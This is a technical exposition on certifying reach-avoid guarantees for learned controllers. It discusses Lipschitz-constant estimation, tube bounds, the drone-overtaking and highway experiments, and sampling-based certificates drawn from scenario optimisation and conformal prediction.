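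In a separate test, splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed sets from 92 to 28, while the run time rose from 2 to 5 milliseconds. Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou ran a quadrotor's neural controller for five times the usual horizon, 42 percent of the computed tubes became infinitely large. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the share to 24 percent.

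Changing the policy can help more than changing the verification tool. The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. Shen and Chou also add the size of the computed sets to the training loss, which made the sets much tighter and the tracking only slightly worse.

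## Where the constants and disturbance bounds come from

The certified lower bound depends on the dynamics model f, the Lipschitz constants L_x, L_d, L_r and L_c, the disturbance bound ε_d and the initial radius ε_x. If these are all correct, every start in a certified ball is in the reach-avoid set. The loop still runs when one of them is wrong, but it may return a positive number for a start that can't reach the target.

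Understating the disturbance bound can give a positive score to a start that may never reach the target. Take the one-dimensional system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the disturbance goes up to 0.5 and the reach-avoid set ends at 0.5. Suppose an engineer has only seen mild conditions and sets ε_d = 0.1. With u = −1 and a ball of radius zero, the loop then gives the start 0.55 a positive score at steps 171 to 173, but a disturbance of 0.5 keeps the system from ever reaching the target from there. Overstating the bound is safe but shrinks the set that any method could certify. The reach-avoid set ends at 1 − ε_d, so every 0.1 added to ε_d removes 0.1 from it.

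### Constants from equations and constants from samples

If the equations are known, we can use calculus to derive constants that provably hold for those equations. In the one-dimensional system, L_x is the coefficient of x. For nonlinear dynamics, the largest norm of the Jacobian over a convex region is a valid Lipschitz constant there, and a computer can bound it with interval arithmetic. Constants for r and c are usually easier to find because the engineer writes those functions down.

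An engineer who has no equations for the system can record its behaviour at many states and take the steepest slope between any two of them. By definition, no such slope exceeds the Lipschitz constant, so this estimate can be too low but never too high. For example, f(x) = x − x³/3 on the interval from −1 to 1 has the constant 1, which its slope reaches only at x = 0. Samples 0.25 apart give a largest slope of 0.979. The tube formula raises the constant to the power t, so after 100 steps this two percent error makes the first term of the tube radius about 8 times too small.

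More samples can correct an underestimated Lipschitz constant if the function is smooth, but without further knowledge of the function, no number of samples guarantees a valid bound. For example, suppose a function has slope 1 everywhere except in a strip 0.001 wide, where the slope is 5. Slopes estimated from samples 0.01 apart never exceed 1.4. For a ferry, the strip could be the edge of a tidal stream.

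Grover, Křetínský and colleagues extend the argument to systems with random transitions in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020). They construct a value function that repeats with a short period. For any finite set of samples, one can choose the period so that every sampled state has the value 1, which leaves the values in between unknown. They compare this to the sampling theorem for signals, where regular measurements determine a signal only if its highest frequency is known. If the constant C is known, a lower bound at one state extends to the states around it, as it did for V_γ. Grover and colleagues leave finding C to domain knowledge or specialised algorithms. They note that methods which assume a constant exists without knowing it may converge in the limit, but can't bound their error while running.

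Samples of f can also prove a Lipschitz constant if a bound M on the size of its second derivative is known from another source. By the mean value theorem, the slope of f somewhere between two neighbouring samples equals the observed slope, so the slope anywhere between them differs from the observed slope by at most M times the spacing. For x − x³/3, M is 2, and samples 0.01 apart prove a constant of 1.02.

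Statistical estimators are meant to correct for the missing steepness. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, compute the slopes between all pairs of samples, fit a smooth probability density to them, and use the point where its upper tail falls below a small threshold as the estimate. They tested this on five functions of one variable whose constants were known, with 100 runs per setting, and every estimate was above the true constant. For x − x³/3, the average estimate was 1.018 with 100 samples and 1.005 with 500 at the same threshold.

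Their theorem is weaker than these results suggest. If the function is twice continuously differentiable and the samples surround a region containing the steepest slope, the theorem shows that the steepest sampled slope is probably close to the true constant, but not that the fitted density raises the estimate above that constant. The probability of missing by more than a margin proportional to δ is at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)), where n is the number of samples, q is the number of input variables and κ is a constant that depends on q. Halving δ without changing this bound takes twice as many samples for one variable and about 8 million times as many (2^23) for twelve. Chakrabarty and colleagues also prove that a controller designed with an overestimate remains valid for the true constant, but this guarantee does not cover underestimates.

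### Bounding a neural network's constant

If the dynamics model is a neural network, its weights are known exactly, so a bound on its Lipschitz constant can be proved. The simplest bound, described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. It is valid for activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1, and takes little compute but is usually loose.

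A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, shows why. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The second layer stretches a change most when both neurons' outputs change by the same amount in the same direction, which never happens here because their inputs always move in opposite directions. Multiplying norms over time steps loosened the tube for the same reason.

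LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, recovers some of this information with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. It uses the fact that, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, each activation function's slope lies in a known range. For ReLU the range is 0 to 1. If a neuron's input changes by v and its output by a, then a(v − a) is never negative. In the example, let x change by δ and the two neurons' outputs by a and b. Then

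```
δ² − (a + b)² = (δ − a + b)² + 2a(δ − a) + 2b(−δ − b)
```

No term on the right can be negative, so the output |x| changes by at most |δ|, which proves the exact constant, 1. LipSDP searches for the multipliers in such a sum (here, the two 2s) for a whole network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron, which avoids known counterexamples to a version with a full matrix of multipliers.

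The semidefinite program grows with the number of neurons, which makes it slow for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits it into one small problem per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. The fastest variant has a closed-form solution. Rounding errors can produce an answer that violates the matrix inequality, so the method checks each solver result against it and uses a simpler variant for any layer that fails.

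Exact methods work only on small networks. *LipBaB* (2021) uses branch and bound, splitting the input region and bounding the constant on each piece until the bound is as precise as required. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports that an approach based on integer programming handled up to tens of neurons. Its own method scales further by bounding the network's derivatives between linear functions, much as CROWN bounds the network's outputs.

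These limits exist because the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute or even approximate. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm approximates it well in two norms. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. It also shows that, under the same conjecture, the exponent in the running time for two-layer networks must grow with the number of inputs, so having few inputs doesn't make the problem easy.

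Two results from 2026 show that the problem stays hard in special cases that looked easier. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that it is still NP-complete for convex networks with one hidden layer, although minimising such a network over its inputs is easy. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, for deep networks with a single input and a single output, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 22/21 unless P = NP. Over 30 time steps, a factor of 22/21 compounds to about 4.

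These results concern worst-case networks and limit only how tight a quickly computed bound can be. The product of norms is still a valid upper bound for every network.

### Local constants and where they hold

A Lipschitz bound that covers only a small ball of inputs can be much tighter than a global one. Within the ball, many ReLU neurons are always on or always off, so their slope is fixed at 1 or 0. Xu and Sivaranjani use this by passing the ball through the network layer by layer and narrowing the range of slopes for each neuron. For a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient at the ball's centre had a norm of 0.0015. For small enough balls, the certified bound came close to 0.0015. The gradient norm at any point in the ball is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant there, so no valid upper bound can be smaller, and the gradient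 norm alone can't serve as a certified upper bound.

Trained networks may show a smaller gain than this random one. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to be smooth, the certified radius from the local bounds was on average 6 times as large as the one from the product of norms. The method can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs, so it can compute L_x and L_d separately for a learned dynamics model.

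A local constant is valid only while the tube stays inside the region for which the constant was computed. An easy mistake is to use the constant to compute the tube and then trust the constant because the tube looks reasonable, which is circular.

For example, take x' = x + 0.1x² + w, with |w| ≤ 0.02. The nominal trajectory stays at 0, and the real one starts within 0.3 of it. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the slope is at most 1.1. If the tube formula uses 1.1 throughout, it gives

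| Step | Radius from the formula | Farthest real state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 2.84 |
| 25 | 5.2 | 31 |

The constant stops being justified at step 4, when the tube leaves the region. The formula's radius remains large enough through step 20. After that it is too small, which can't be detected from the formula alone.

Recomputing the constants on the current ball at every step, as described earlier, avoids the circular argument because that ball has already been proven to contain the state. Alternatively, the loop can use a region fixed in advance, check at every step that the whole ball lies inside that region, and stop if the ball doesn't.

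### Model error as a disturbance

All these methods bound the learned network. For example, a proof that a learned model stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.05 per step holds for the model's predictions everywhere, including places where it had no training data and is badly wrong. The proof doesn't limit how much the real machine stretches distances.

To connect the two, write the real motion as the model's prediction f̂ plus an error w_t:

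```
x̃_{t+1} = f̂(x̃_t, ū_t, d_t) + w_t,   ‖w_t‖ ≤ ε_w
Δ_{t+1} = L_x Δ_t + L_d ε_d + ε_w
```

L_x and L_d are now the model's Lipschitz constants. The bound doesn't use a Lipschitz constant for the real system, so the real system doesn't need to be Lipschitz. But ε_w has to bound the error at every state in the tube, and a small training error doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose the model is off by at most 0.001 at every recorded transition, and every relevant combination of state and input lies within 0.05 of a recorded one. If the model and the real system both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, the error can change by up to 2.1 per unit of distance. The provable bound is then 0.001 + 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.106, about a hundred times the observed error. Over 15 steps, an error of 0.001 per step adds 0.02 to the tube radius, but an error of 0.106 adds 2.3. The gate in the drone race is only 0.3 metres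 from centre to edge. The calculation also depends on the real system's Lipschitz constant, which we can't prove from the recorded data.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the dynamics into a known physical model and an unknown error, which they learn with a statistical model. They assume Lipschitz constants for both parts and for the policy. They also assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of the model's standard deviation from its prediction at every state and input. They then guarantee, with the same probability, that every trajectory starting in a certain set converges to a goal state.

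Berkenkamp and colleagues note that most physical models are accurate near the operating point and get worse farther away. An error bound measured while a drone hovers may therefore be too small for an aggressive overtaking manoeuvre. Their error bound depends on the state, which would also suit the tube, since each step could use the largest error within the current ball.

Li and colleagues use the disturbance d to represent both model mismatch and the actions of other agents, and suggest estimating its bound from prior data or a physical model. As with Lipschitz constants, a bound estimated from data alone may be too low, because the largest recorded disturbance may not be the largest possible one.

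The disturbance also has to appear in the right equations. In the drone race, d is an uncertain acceleration of the other drone, up to 0.1 m/s², while the model treats the certified drone's own acceleration as exact. If the certified drone's motors deliver 0.1 m/s² less than commanded, its position is off by about 0.1 metres after 1.5 seconds, which is a third of the distance from the gate's centre to its edge. Adding a separate disturbance of this size would raise the combined bound from 0.1 to 0.14.

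An additive disturbance describes some errors only crudely. An actuator that is 5 percent too weak makes no error when the command is zero, and the error from a delay depends on past inputs. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe such effects with inequalities that link an uncertain component's input to its output over time. They combine these inequalities with a linear system and a neural network in a feedback loop.

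Reducing the network to a single Lipschitz constant makes this analysis fast but loses the interaction between the network and the system, while keeping every neuron preserves that interaction but scales badly. Wang and colleagues compromise with a method whose final matrix condition grows with the widths of the last two layers but not with the depth. If the condition holds, the summed squared differences between two trajectories' outputs are at most γ times the summed squared differences between their disturbances, plus a term for their starting states. If the output is the whole state, this also gives a tube for the feedback policy. When the trajectories start from the same state, the tube's radius after t steps of disturbance is at most √(γt) ε_d, which grows far more slowly than powers of L_x when L_x is above 1. The method requires everything apart from the network and the uncertain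 component to be linear.

### Between time steps and at the start

The certificate checks r and c only at discrete times. A vehicle moving at up to 2 m/s travels at most 0.2 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds, so between two checks it is never more than 0.1 metres from the nearer checked position. For constraints on position, subtracting another 0.1 L_c from every margin accounts for this motion, as long as the speed limit holds throughout the step.

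The update formula can also add error. For the double integrator, p' = p + 0.1v omits the distance gained by accelerating during the step, which is 0.005 metres at 1 m/s². Over 15 steps at full acceleration, this error grows to 0.075 metres. Adding 0.005 times the acceleration removes it if the acceleration is constant within each step. For nonlinear systems, a solver can enclose the exact motion, as Duggirala and colleagues do.

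The initial radius ε_x covers errors in the state estimate as long as they never exceed ε_x. With precomputed balls, the estimation error takes up part of the radius. If the radius is 0.1 and the estimate can be off by 0.04, the estimate must lie within 0.06 of a certified centre.

In twelve dimensions, a radius of 0.1 allows only a small error in each coordinate. An error of 0.03 in every coordinate already gives a total distance of 0.104. Six of the coordinates are the position and velocity of the other drone, which may be hard to measure. Estimators such as the Kalman filter give a likely size for the error instead of a hard limit, so any finite radius leaves some probability that the real state is outside the ball.

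The model does not cover flat batteries or failed position sensors, which caused the crashes that Li and colleagues excluded from their results. Treating a loss of power as a disturbance would make ε_d as large as the control input. In the one-dimensional system, the disturbance could then cancel the control completely, and the reach-avoid set would shrink to the states between −2 and 0, which drift into the target without control.

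### When there are no trusted equations

For some tasks, nobody can write down the dynamics or even the constraint. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) studied how a robot arm could handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They trained a world model, which compresses camera images into a latent state (a long list of numbers) and predicts how an action changes it. A classifier trained on labelled images replaces the constraint function c. Reinforcement learning then finds a value function and a safety policy using only the world model's predictions. When the predicted value after an action is at or below a threshold, a safety filter replaces that action with the safety policy's.

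They write that even an optimal solution would give assurance only in situations covered by the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The evidence that the filter works is therefore experimental.

Compared with the exact solution for a simulated car with three state variables, the learned value function wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. From 250 starts where the exact controller stays safe, the learned policy stayed safe in 240, compared with 246 for a policy trained with the true state and dynamics. On the real robot, applying the filter to a policy trained on unsafe ways of lifting the bag reduced the number of runs with spills by 63.6 percent, but about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still ended in a spill.

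Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on data in which the car never turned right. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. This error was cautious because the data left out a way to escape. If the data left out a hazard instead, I would expect the filter to classify unsafe states as safe.

One could run the Lipschitz certificate inside such a world model, since the methods above can bound its networks' Lipschitz constants. For the bag task, the latent state has 256 × 384 (about 98,000) numbers, so the bound would probably be very loose. Even a positive bound would prove only that predicted trajectories avoid the states the classifier labels as failures. Extending the proof to the real bag would also require an error bound ε_w for the latent predictions and a guarantee that the classifier recognises every spill. The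 cameras also can't see the sweets inside the bag, so two bags that look the same may behave differently.

Later work tackles the world model's errors directly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the filter's reliance on imagined futures, both in training and at runtime. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses safety analysis when those futures are wrong. In the standard filter it describes as background, the user still chooses the safety threshold. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the robot and 0.4 in a simulated lifting task to leave room for errors. They didn't derive either number from a bound on the world model's error.

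## Covering a region, and what the drone and highway experiments showed

Each run of the check covers one ball of starting states. Li and colleagues use it both online and offline. Online, the controller checks the ball around the current state while the machine is running. Offline, an engineer lists enough states for the balls around them to cover a region of interest, such as the space in front of the gate in the drone race, and checks each ball in advance. The certified set is then the union of the balls that pass.

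### Checking during operation

An online check can be used to decide when to start a manoeuvre. A drone that can safely follow another one checks its state at every time step, and begins to overtake only when a check passes. A flight of 1.5 seconds with steps of 0.1 seconds needs about 15 checks, however many dimensions the state has. But nobody knows beforehand where the checks will pass, so a planner can't rely on them when choosing a route.

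For the check, Li and colleagues have in mind a safety filter that Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested on an autonomous car in *ISAACS*. The filter simulates one action of the ordinary controller, followed by a learned fallback policy. It then encloses the car's possible motion in a sequence of sets, enlarges these by the car's outline and looks for collisions.

Computing time matters because a check that takes a full time step finishes one step late. In 0.1 seconds, a drone flying at 0.7 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² moves 0.07 metres and gains 0.1 m/s. Its state has then moved a distance of 0.12, which puts it outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the starting state. The controller therefore has to predict the drone's next state and check the ball around that prediction.

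Choi and colleagues list distributional shift as a limitation, since the policy is learned offline and may later meet unfamiliar states. The check then passes less often but remains sound, because a poor policy only lowers the bound. A change in the other drone's behaviour is more serious, because the model assumes that this drone flies to the gate under a known controller, give or take 0.1 m/s² of acceleration. If it brakes at 0.5 m/s² to block the overtaking drone, the certificate no longer applies.

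### How many balls a region needs

The cost of one check grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of checks needed to cover a region grows much faster. A simple cover cuts the region into cubes and puts a ball around each. A cube fits into a ball of radius 0.1 if its diagonal is at most 0.2, so in n dimensions its side is 0.2/√n, and a box with sides of length 1 contains about (5√n)^n such cubes:

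| Dimensions | Balls, cubic grid | Fewest balls by volume | Time for the grid at 10 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 32 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 650 | 240 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 3.4 million | 190,000 | 4 days |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^11 | 3.9 × 10^9 | 3,100 years |
| 12 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 7.5 × 10^11 | 2.3 million years |

The third column divides the volume of the box by the volume of one ball, so no arrangement can cover the box with fewer balls. Even that many balls would take more than 2,000 years in 12 dimensions.

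Even on a graphics processor, checking the 12-dimensional grid would take about 3,800 years. That estimate uses the rate reported by Smith and colleagues, who worked on the same drone task and re-checked a two-dimensional grid of 468 points in 77 milliseconds on average. They call fine-grained grid verification intractable.

Fewer balls would be needed if they were larger, but the drone task limits their size. The drone has to end up within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre line, and replayed inputs never shrink an initial sideways position error, so no ball with a radius above 0.3 can pass. Tripling the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 divides the number of balls by 3^12, or about 530,000, which leaves 1.4 billion on the cubic grid. Almost none of these would pass, because a ball of radius 0.3 leaves no room for the error to grow.

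An offline cover is practical when only a few coordinates vary. If every race begins with the same speeds and the other drone in the same place, an engineer needs to cover only the overtaking drone's possible starting positions. The remaining coordinates still have to be accurate, since errors in them use up part of the ball's radius.

### What a plotted slice shows

Li and colleagues plot their certified sets for the drone race over two coordinates, the overtaking drone's x and y position. These plots are better read as slices, with the other ten coordinates held fixed, although Li and colleagues describe the plot of the learned value function as a projection. In the two flights they show, for example, the overtaking drone starts at a forward speed of 0.7 m/s. The other drone starts 2.2 metres before the gate and 0.4 metres to the side, with a forward speed of 0.3 m/s.

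Each coloured point in the slice represents a ball in 12 dimensions, so the certificate also covers changes in the other ten coordinates, up to a total distance of 0.1. If the check passed everywhere in a slice through the unit box, the balls would fill at most 2.6 × 10^−10 of the box's volume. The plot gives no information about a race in which the other drone starts at 0.6 m/s.

Li and colleagues drew 10,000 random states and used the share that passed the check to estimate the volume of the set of all states that would pass, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This share is useful for online checks because it estimates the chance that a random state passes. But the 10,000 checks don't certify a region of that volume, because their balls together fill at most one part in 75 million of a unit box.

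### The two tasks

In the drone task, two Crazyflie drones compete to fly through a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres. Each has three position and three velocity coordinates, which gives 12 state variables in total. The controlled drone starts behind the other and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. It reaches the target set when it is ahead of the other drone, moving faster than it, and within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre line both sideways and vertically. On the way, it has to avoid the air pushed down by the other drone's propellers. It must stay at least 0.45 metres away horizontally if the drones are level, and 0.63 metres away if the other drone is one metre higher.

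The certificate covers the overtaking manoeuvre but not the flight through the gate. One pictured flight starts 2.5 metres before the gate, and the drone can travel at most about 2.1 metres in the 15-step (1.5-second) horizon, so the certified part ends before the gate. The constraints on the approach also stop the drone from going more than 0.05 metres past the gate before it reaches the target set.

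The highway task was run only in simulation. A car overtakes a second vehicle while avoiding a third that approaches from the opposite direction. The controlled car follows a nonlinear unicycle model with four state variables: two position coordinates, speed and heading. The other two vehicles each have two position coordinates and a speed, so the full state has 10 variables. Their sideways positions vary between runs but stay constant during a run, and the disturbance acts on their acceleration. The horizon is 30 steps.

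The choice of certificate matters in the drone experiment. With a starting radius of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.1 m/s², the Lipschitz tube has a radius of at least 0.29 after 10 steps. The tube must fit into a corridor that is 0.3 metres from centre to edge, so the Lipschitz check can only certify arrivals within 10 steps. With a Lipschitz constant of √2 for r, the limit drops to 6 steps. The cone-programming check needs a sideways margin of only 0.18 metres at step 15.

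### Success rates

Li and colleagues compared their policy with three constrained reinforcement-learning methods, which maximise a sum of rewards while trying to respect the constraints: DDPG-Lagrangian (DDPG-L), SAC-Lagrangian (SAC-L) and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They drew starting states uniformly from three sets and simulated every policy under random disturbances. CPO didn't converge on the drone task. Li and colleagues report these percentages of runs that reached the target safely:

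| Task | Starting states | DDPG-L | SAC-L | CPO | Their policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | large bounded region | 57.16 | 72.91 | – | 76.55 |
| Drones | learned set | 62.76 | 80.06 | – | 88.89 |
| Drones | cone-programming certified set | 96.73 | 99.48 | – | 100 |
| Highway | large bounded region | 75.12 | 63.43 | 55.52 | 87.82 |
| Highway | learned set | 94.30 | 91.49 | 95.66 | 99.24 |
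| Highway | cone-programming certified set | 91.11 | 88.50 | 94.51 | 100 |

The large region gives the fairest comparison between policies. The learned set favours Li and colleagues' policy because it contains the starts from which their network predicts success. On the drone task, their policy leads SAC-L by 3.6 percentage points in the large region and 8.8 points in the learned set.

The drone results confirm that the learned set needs checking. The learned policy failed from 11 percent of the starts that the network classified as successful. The true failure rate is probably higher, because a policy that succeeds against random disturbances may still fail against the worst one.

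The rival policies' failures in the certified set don't contradict the certificate, which guarantees only that some inputs succeed. On the highway, all three rivals did worse in the certified set than in the learned set, so the certified starts there aren't simply the easy ones. On the drone task, the rivals did much better in the certified set, so those starts do seem easier.

The table's success rates also imply an upper limit on the size of the certified sets, if each lies inside the learned set as Li and colleagues describe. On the drone task, DDPG-L succeeded from 96.73 percent of the certified set but only 62.76 percent of the learned set. The certified set can fill at most 65 percent of the learned set, because otherwise DDPG-L's successes in the certified part alone would exceed its total across the learned set. On the highway task, the same argument applied to DDPG-L's failures gives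 a limit of 64 percent. Both limits ignore sampling error.

### What a perfect score can confirm

The simulations run the feedback policy under random disturbances, while the proof covers the replayed inputs under every permitted disturbance. The feedback policy could have failed from a certified start even if the proof were correct, so its success rate of 100 percent doesn't validate the deterministic guarantee, although Li and colleagues write that it does.

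Random disturbances are also much milder than the worst case. Suppose the simulator draws the other drone's extra acceleration along one axis independently at each step, uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s². After 15 steps, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.018 metres. A constant acceleration of 0.1 m/s² produces an error of 0.105 metres, almost six times as much. Over 30 steps, the ratio rises to about eight.

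A more direct test would replay the recorded inputs against disturbances chosen to cause a failure. For drones with linear dynamics, one simple choice is a constant push in a well-chosen direction. The disturbance policy from training would also be a harder test than random noise. If the replayed inputs failed in the same model under a permitted disturbance, there would be a mistake in the constants, the code or the proof.

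The proof doesn't cover the deployed policy, but the perfect score suggests that this policy rarely fails from certified starts under ordinary disturbances. If someone compares saved policies, as jamesjingqili recommends, and picks the one with the highest success rate on the test starts, that rate slightly overestimates the policy's true success rate.

### Computing time and the discount factor

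Li and colleagues timed both certificates on 10,000 random states in each task, with balls of radius 0.1, and found both fast enough to run at 10 Hz.

At that rate, each of the 192 small programs in a full cone-programming check for the drones can take only about half a millisecond on average. According to jamesjingqili, this speed depends heavily on a fast solver called Clarabel. The code could be made faster, because it doesn't yet use the structure of the problems, such as the fact that the equations for one drone axis don't involve the other axes.

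Li and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ and measured the volumes of the learned set and both certified sets. A small γ can make the learned set too small, because numerical errors hide the tiny values of late arrivals. A large γ can make the value function discontinuous, which destabilises training and leads to worse policies.

The certified sets depend on γ only through the trained policy. On average, policies trained with a larger γ took longer to reach the target, and late arrivals are harder to certify because the tube has more time to grow. A smaller γ might therefore help certification even though it shrinks the learned set, provided the policy is still good.

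Li and colleagues chose γ = 0.95 for both tasks. Their theorem guarantees a Lipschitz continuous value function for γ up to a limit, which is 1/1.051 = 0.951 for a double integrator with steps of 0.1 seconds. They found that the critic loss fell faster at 0.95 than at 0.9999, and think Lipschitz continuity is the likely reason.

The contraction factor could also explain this result. Reducing an initial error a hundredfold takes 90 exact Bellman updates at γ = 0.95 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. Separating the two explanations would require changing only the continuity while keeping γ the same.

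### The fifty flights

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues drew 50 starting states from the plotted set certified by cone programming. The overtaking drone passed the other drone from every starting state, even though the other drone's acceleration was uncertain. They excluded a few crashes as outliers and attributed them to low batteries or to natural light disrupting the Vicon motion-capture system that tracks the drones' positions.

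These flights test the model against real motor delays, air resistance and measurement errors, which the simulations can't do because they use the same model as the certificate. The results suggest that the model and the feedback policy were good enough for this manoeuvre in this room. But the starts came from one slice of the state space, so the flights provide little evidence about other speeds or other positions of the second drone.

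If the flights were independent, fifty successes would also be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 5.8 percent. This rate applies only to flights with a charged battery and working sensors. Excluding the other crashes is reasonable when testing the certificate, which assumes that both work, but an operator who wants to know how often the drone will crash would have to count them.

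## Replacing worst-case bounds by sampled ones

The calculation that gave an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the failure rate after fifty successful flights also works for simulated runs, which cost much less. A probabilistic certificate uses it to bound the share of states that a method wrongly certifies.

Suppose an engineer draws N starting states independently from a set S, simulates the policy from each, and sees no failures. If the policy failed from more than a fraction ε of S, the chance of N successes in a row would be below (1 − ε)^N. So if N is large enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the engineer can conclude with confidence 1 − β that the policy fails from at most a fraction ε of the states in S. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, 66 successful runs are enough.

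The risk level ε is a share of states, while β is the chance that the sample was misleading. Making β very small requires few extra samples, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but halving ε doubles N.

A few failures only weaken the result. If k of the N runs fail, the guarantee holds for any ε that satisfies

```
sum over i = 0,…,k of  C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i)  ≤  β
```

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if the true share is ε. With one failure, the same ε and β take 89 runs instead of 66.

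None of these numbers depends on how many variables the state has. In 12 dimensions, 66 runs are still enough, whereas covering a unit box with balls of radius 0.1 took 7 × 10^14 checks on a cubic grid. Sampling needs far fewer checks because it measures the volume of the failures without locating them. In high dimensions, though, a failure region with a small volume can still be wide. A block that spans 56 percent of every axis fills only a thousandth of the 12-dimensional box.

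### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

Scenario optimisation extends this argument from testing a fixed set to choosing numbers from data. Suppose we want the smallest radius ρ that covers the distance between two simulated trajectories. Each of the N sampled pairs of trajectories adds the constraint that ρ must be at least the distance for that pair, so the solution is the largest sampled distance. The distance for a new pair exceeds this radius only if it is the largest of all N + 1, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1) on average.

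O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the general version for convex problems with d decision variables. They focus on problems where the solution depends on exactly d of the samples. The share of new samples whose constraints the solution violates is then at most d/(N + 1) on average. The chance that this share exceeds ε is at most the binomial sum above with k = d − 1. The user may also discard r outliers by a fixed procedure, which raises k to r + d − 1.

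Many papers use a simpler formula that guarantees the same ε and β:

```
N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d)
```

It is easy to apply but overestimates the number of samples needed. With d = 1, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it gives 158 instead of 66.

Conformal prediction gives every sample a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the sample is, such as the negative of a run's safety margin. If the samples are independent draws from one distribution, a new score is equally likely to take any rank among itself and the N earlier scores. With 99 earlier scores, the new one exceeds the 90th smallest of them with probability 10 percent, whatever the distribution. This probability is an average over all possible sets of 99 scores, and for a particular set it can be higher or lower.

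Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, prove that scenario optimization and conformal prediction give the same guarantee. Split conformal prediction, the usual form, ranks scores from data set aside for that purpose. This amounts to a one-variable scenario problem of finding the lowest threshold above all the sampled scores that remain after discarding the k highest. The same binomial sum then gives the distribution of the true share of scores above the threshold, so the same N, k and β give the same ε.

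Lin and Bansal believe that their proof was the first to show a strong relationship between conformal prediction and scenario optimization. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe their later result as the first formal connection. Their result also covers the other direction, using conformal prediction to recover the average violation bound for d variables. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the link to general design algorithms that sample and discard, and adds a rule for combining several certificates into one for a whole system.

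### Raising the threshold of a learned value function

The certified lower bound does not use the learned value function V_θ. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use V_θ to rank states. They start from DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. In most of their examples, a system must avoid a collision for a fixed time, so "safe" here means safe until that time ends.

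Some states with a positive V_θ are unsafe, so the algorithm looks for a higher threshold δ. It draws N states with V_θ above the current δ and simulates the learned policy from each. If any run fails, it raises δ to the highest V_θ among the failed starts and draws a new batch. It stops at the first batch without failures, usually after three or four rounds. The certified set contains the states with V_θ > δ. A badly trained network makes this set smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

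They chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10^−16, which takes 75,683 runs per batch. Afterwards they drew a million new states from each certified set to measure the true failure rate:

| System | State variables | Share of the learned safe set lost | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | – | 5 |

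The guarantee allows 1,000 failures per million. The measured rates are much lower because a batch this large supports a tighter bound than the simple formula gives. The expected failure rate is about 1/(N + 1), or 13 per million.

Any batch the algorithm tests can pass by luck, so the error probability should be β times the number of batches. This makes no practical difference here, because β is tiny and the batches are larger than necessary.

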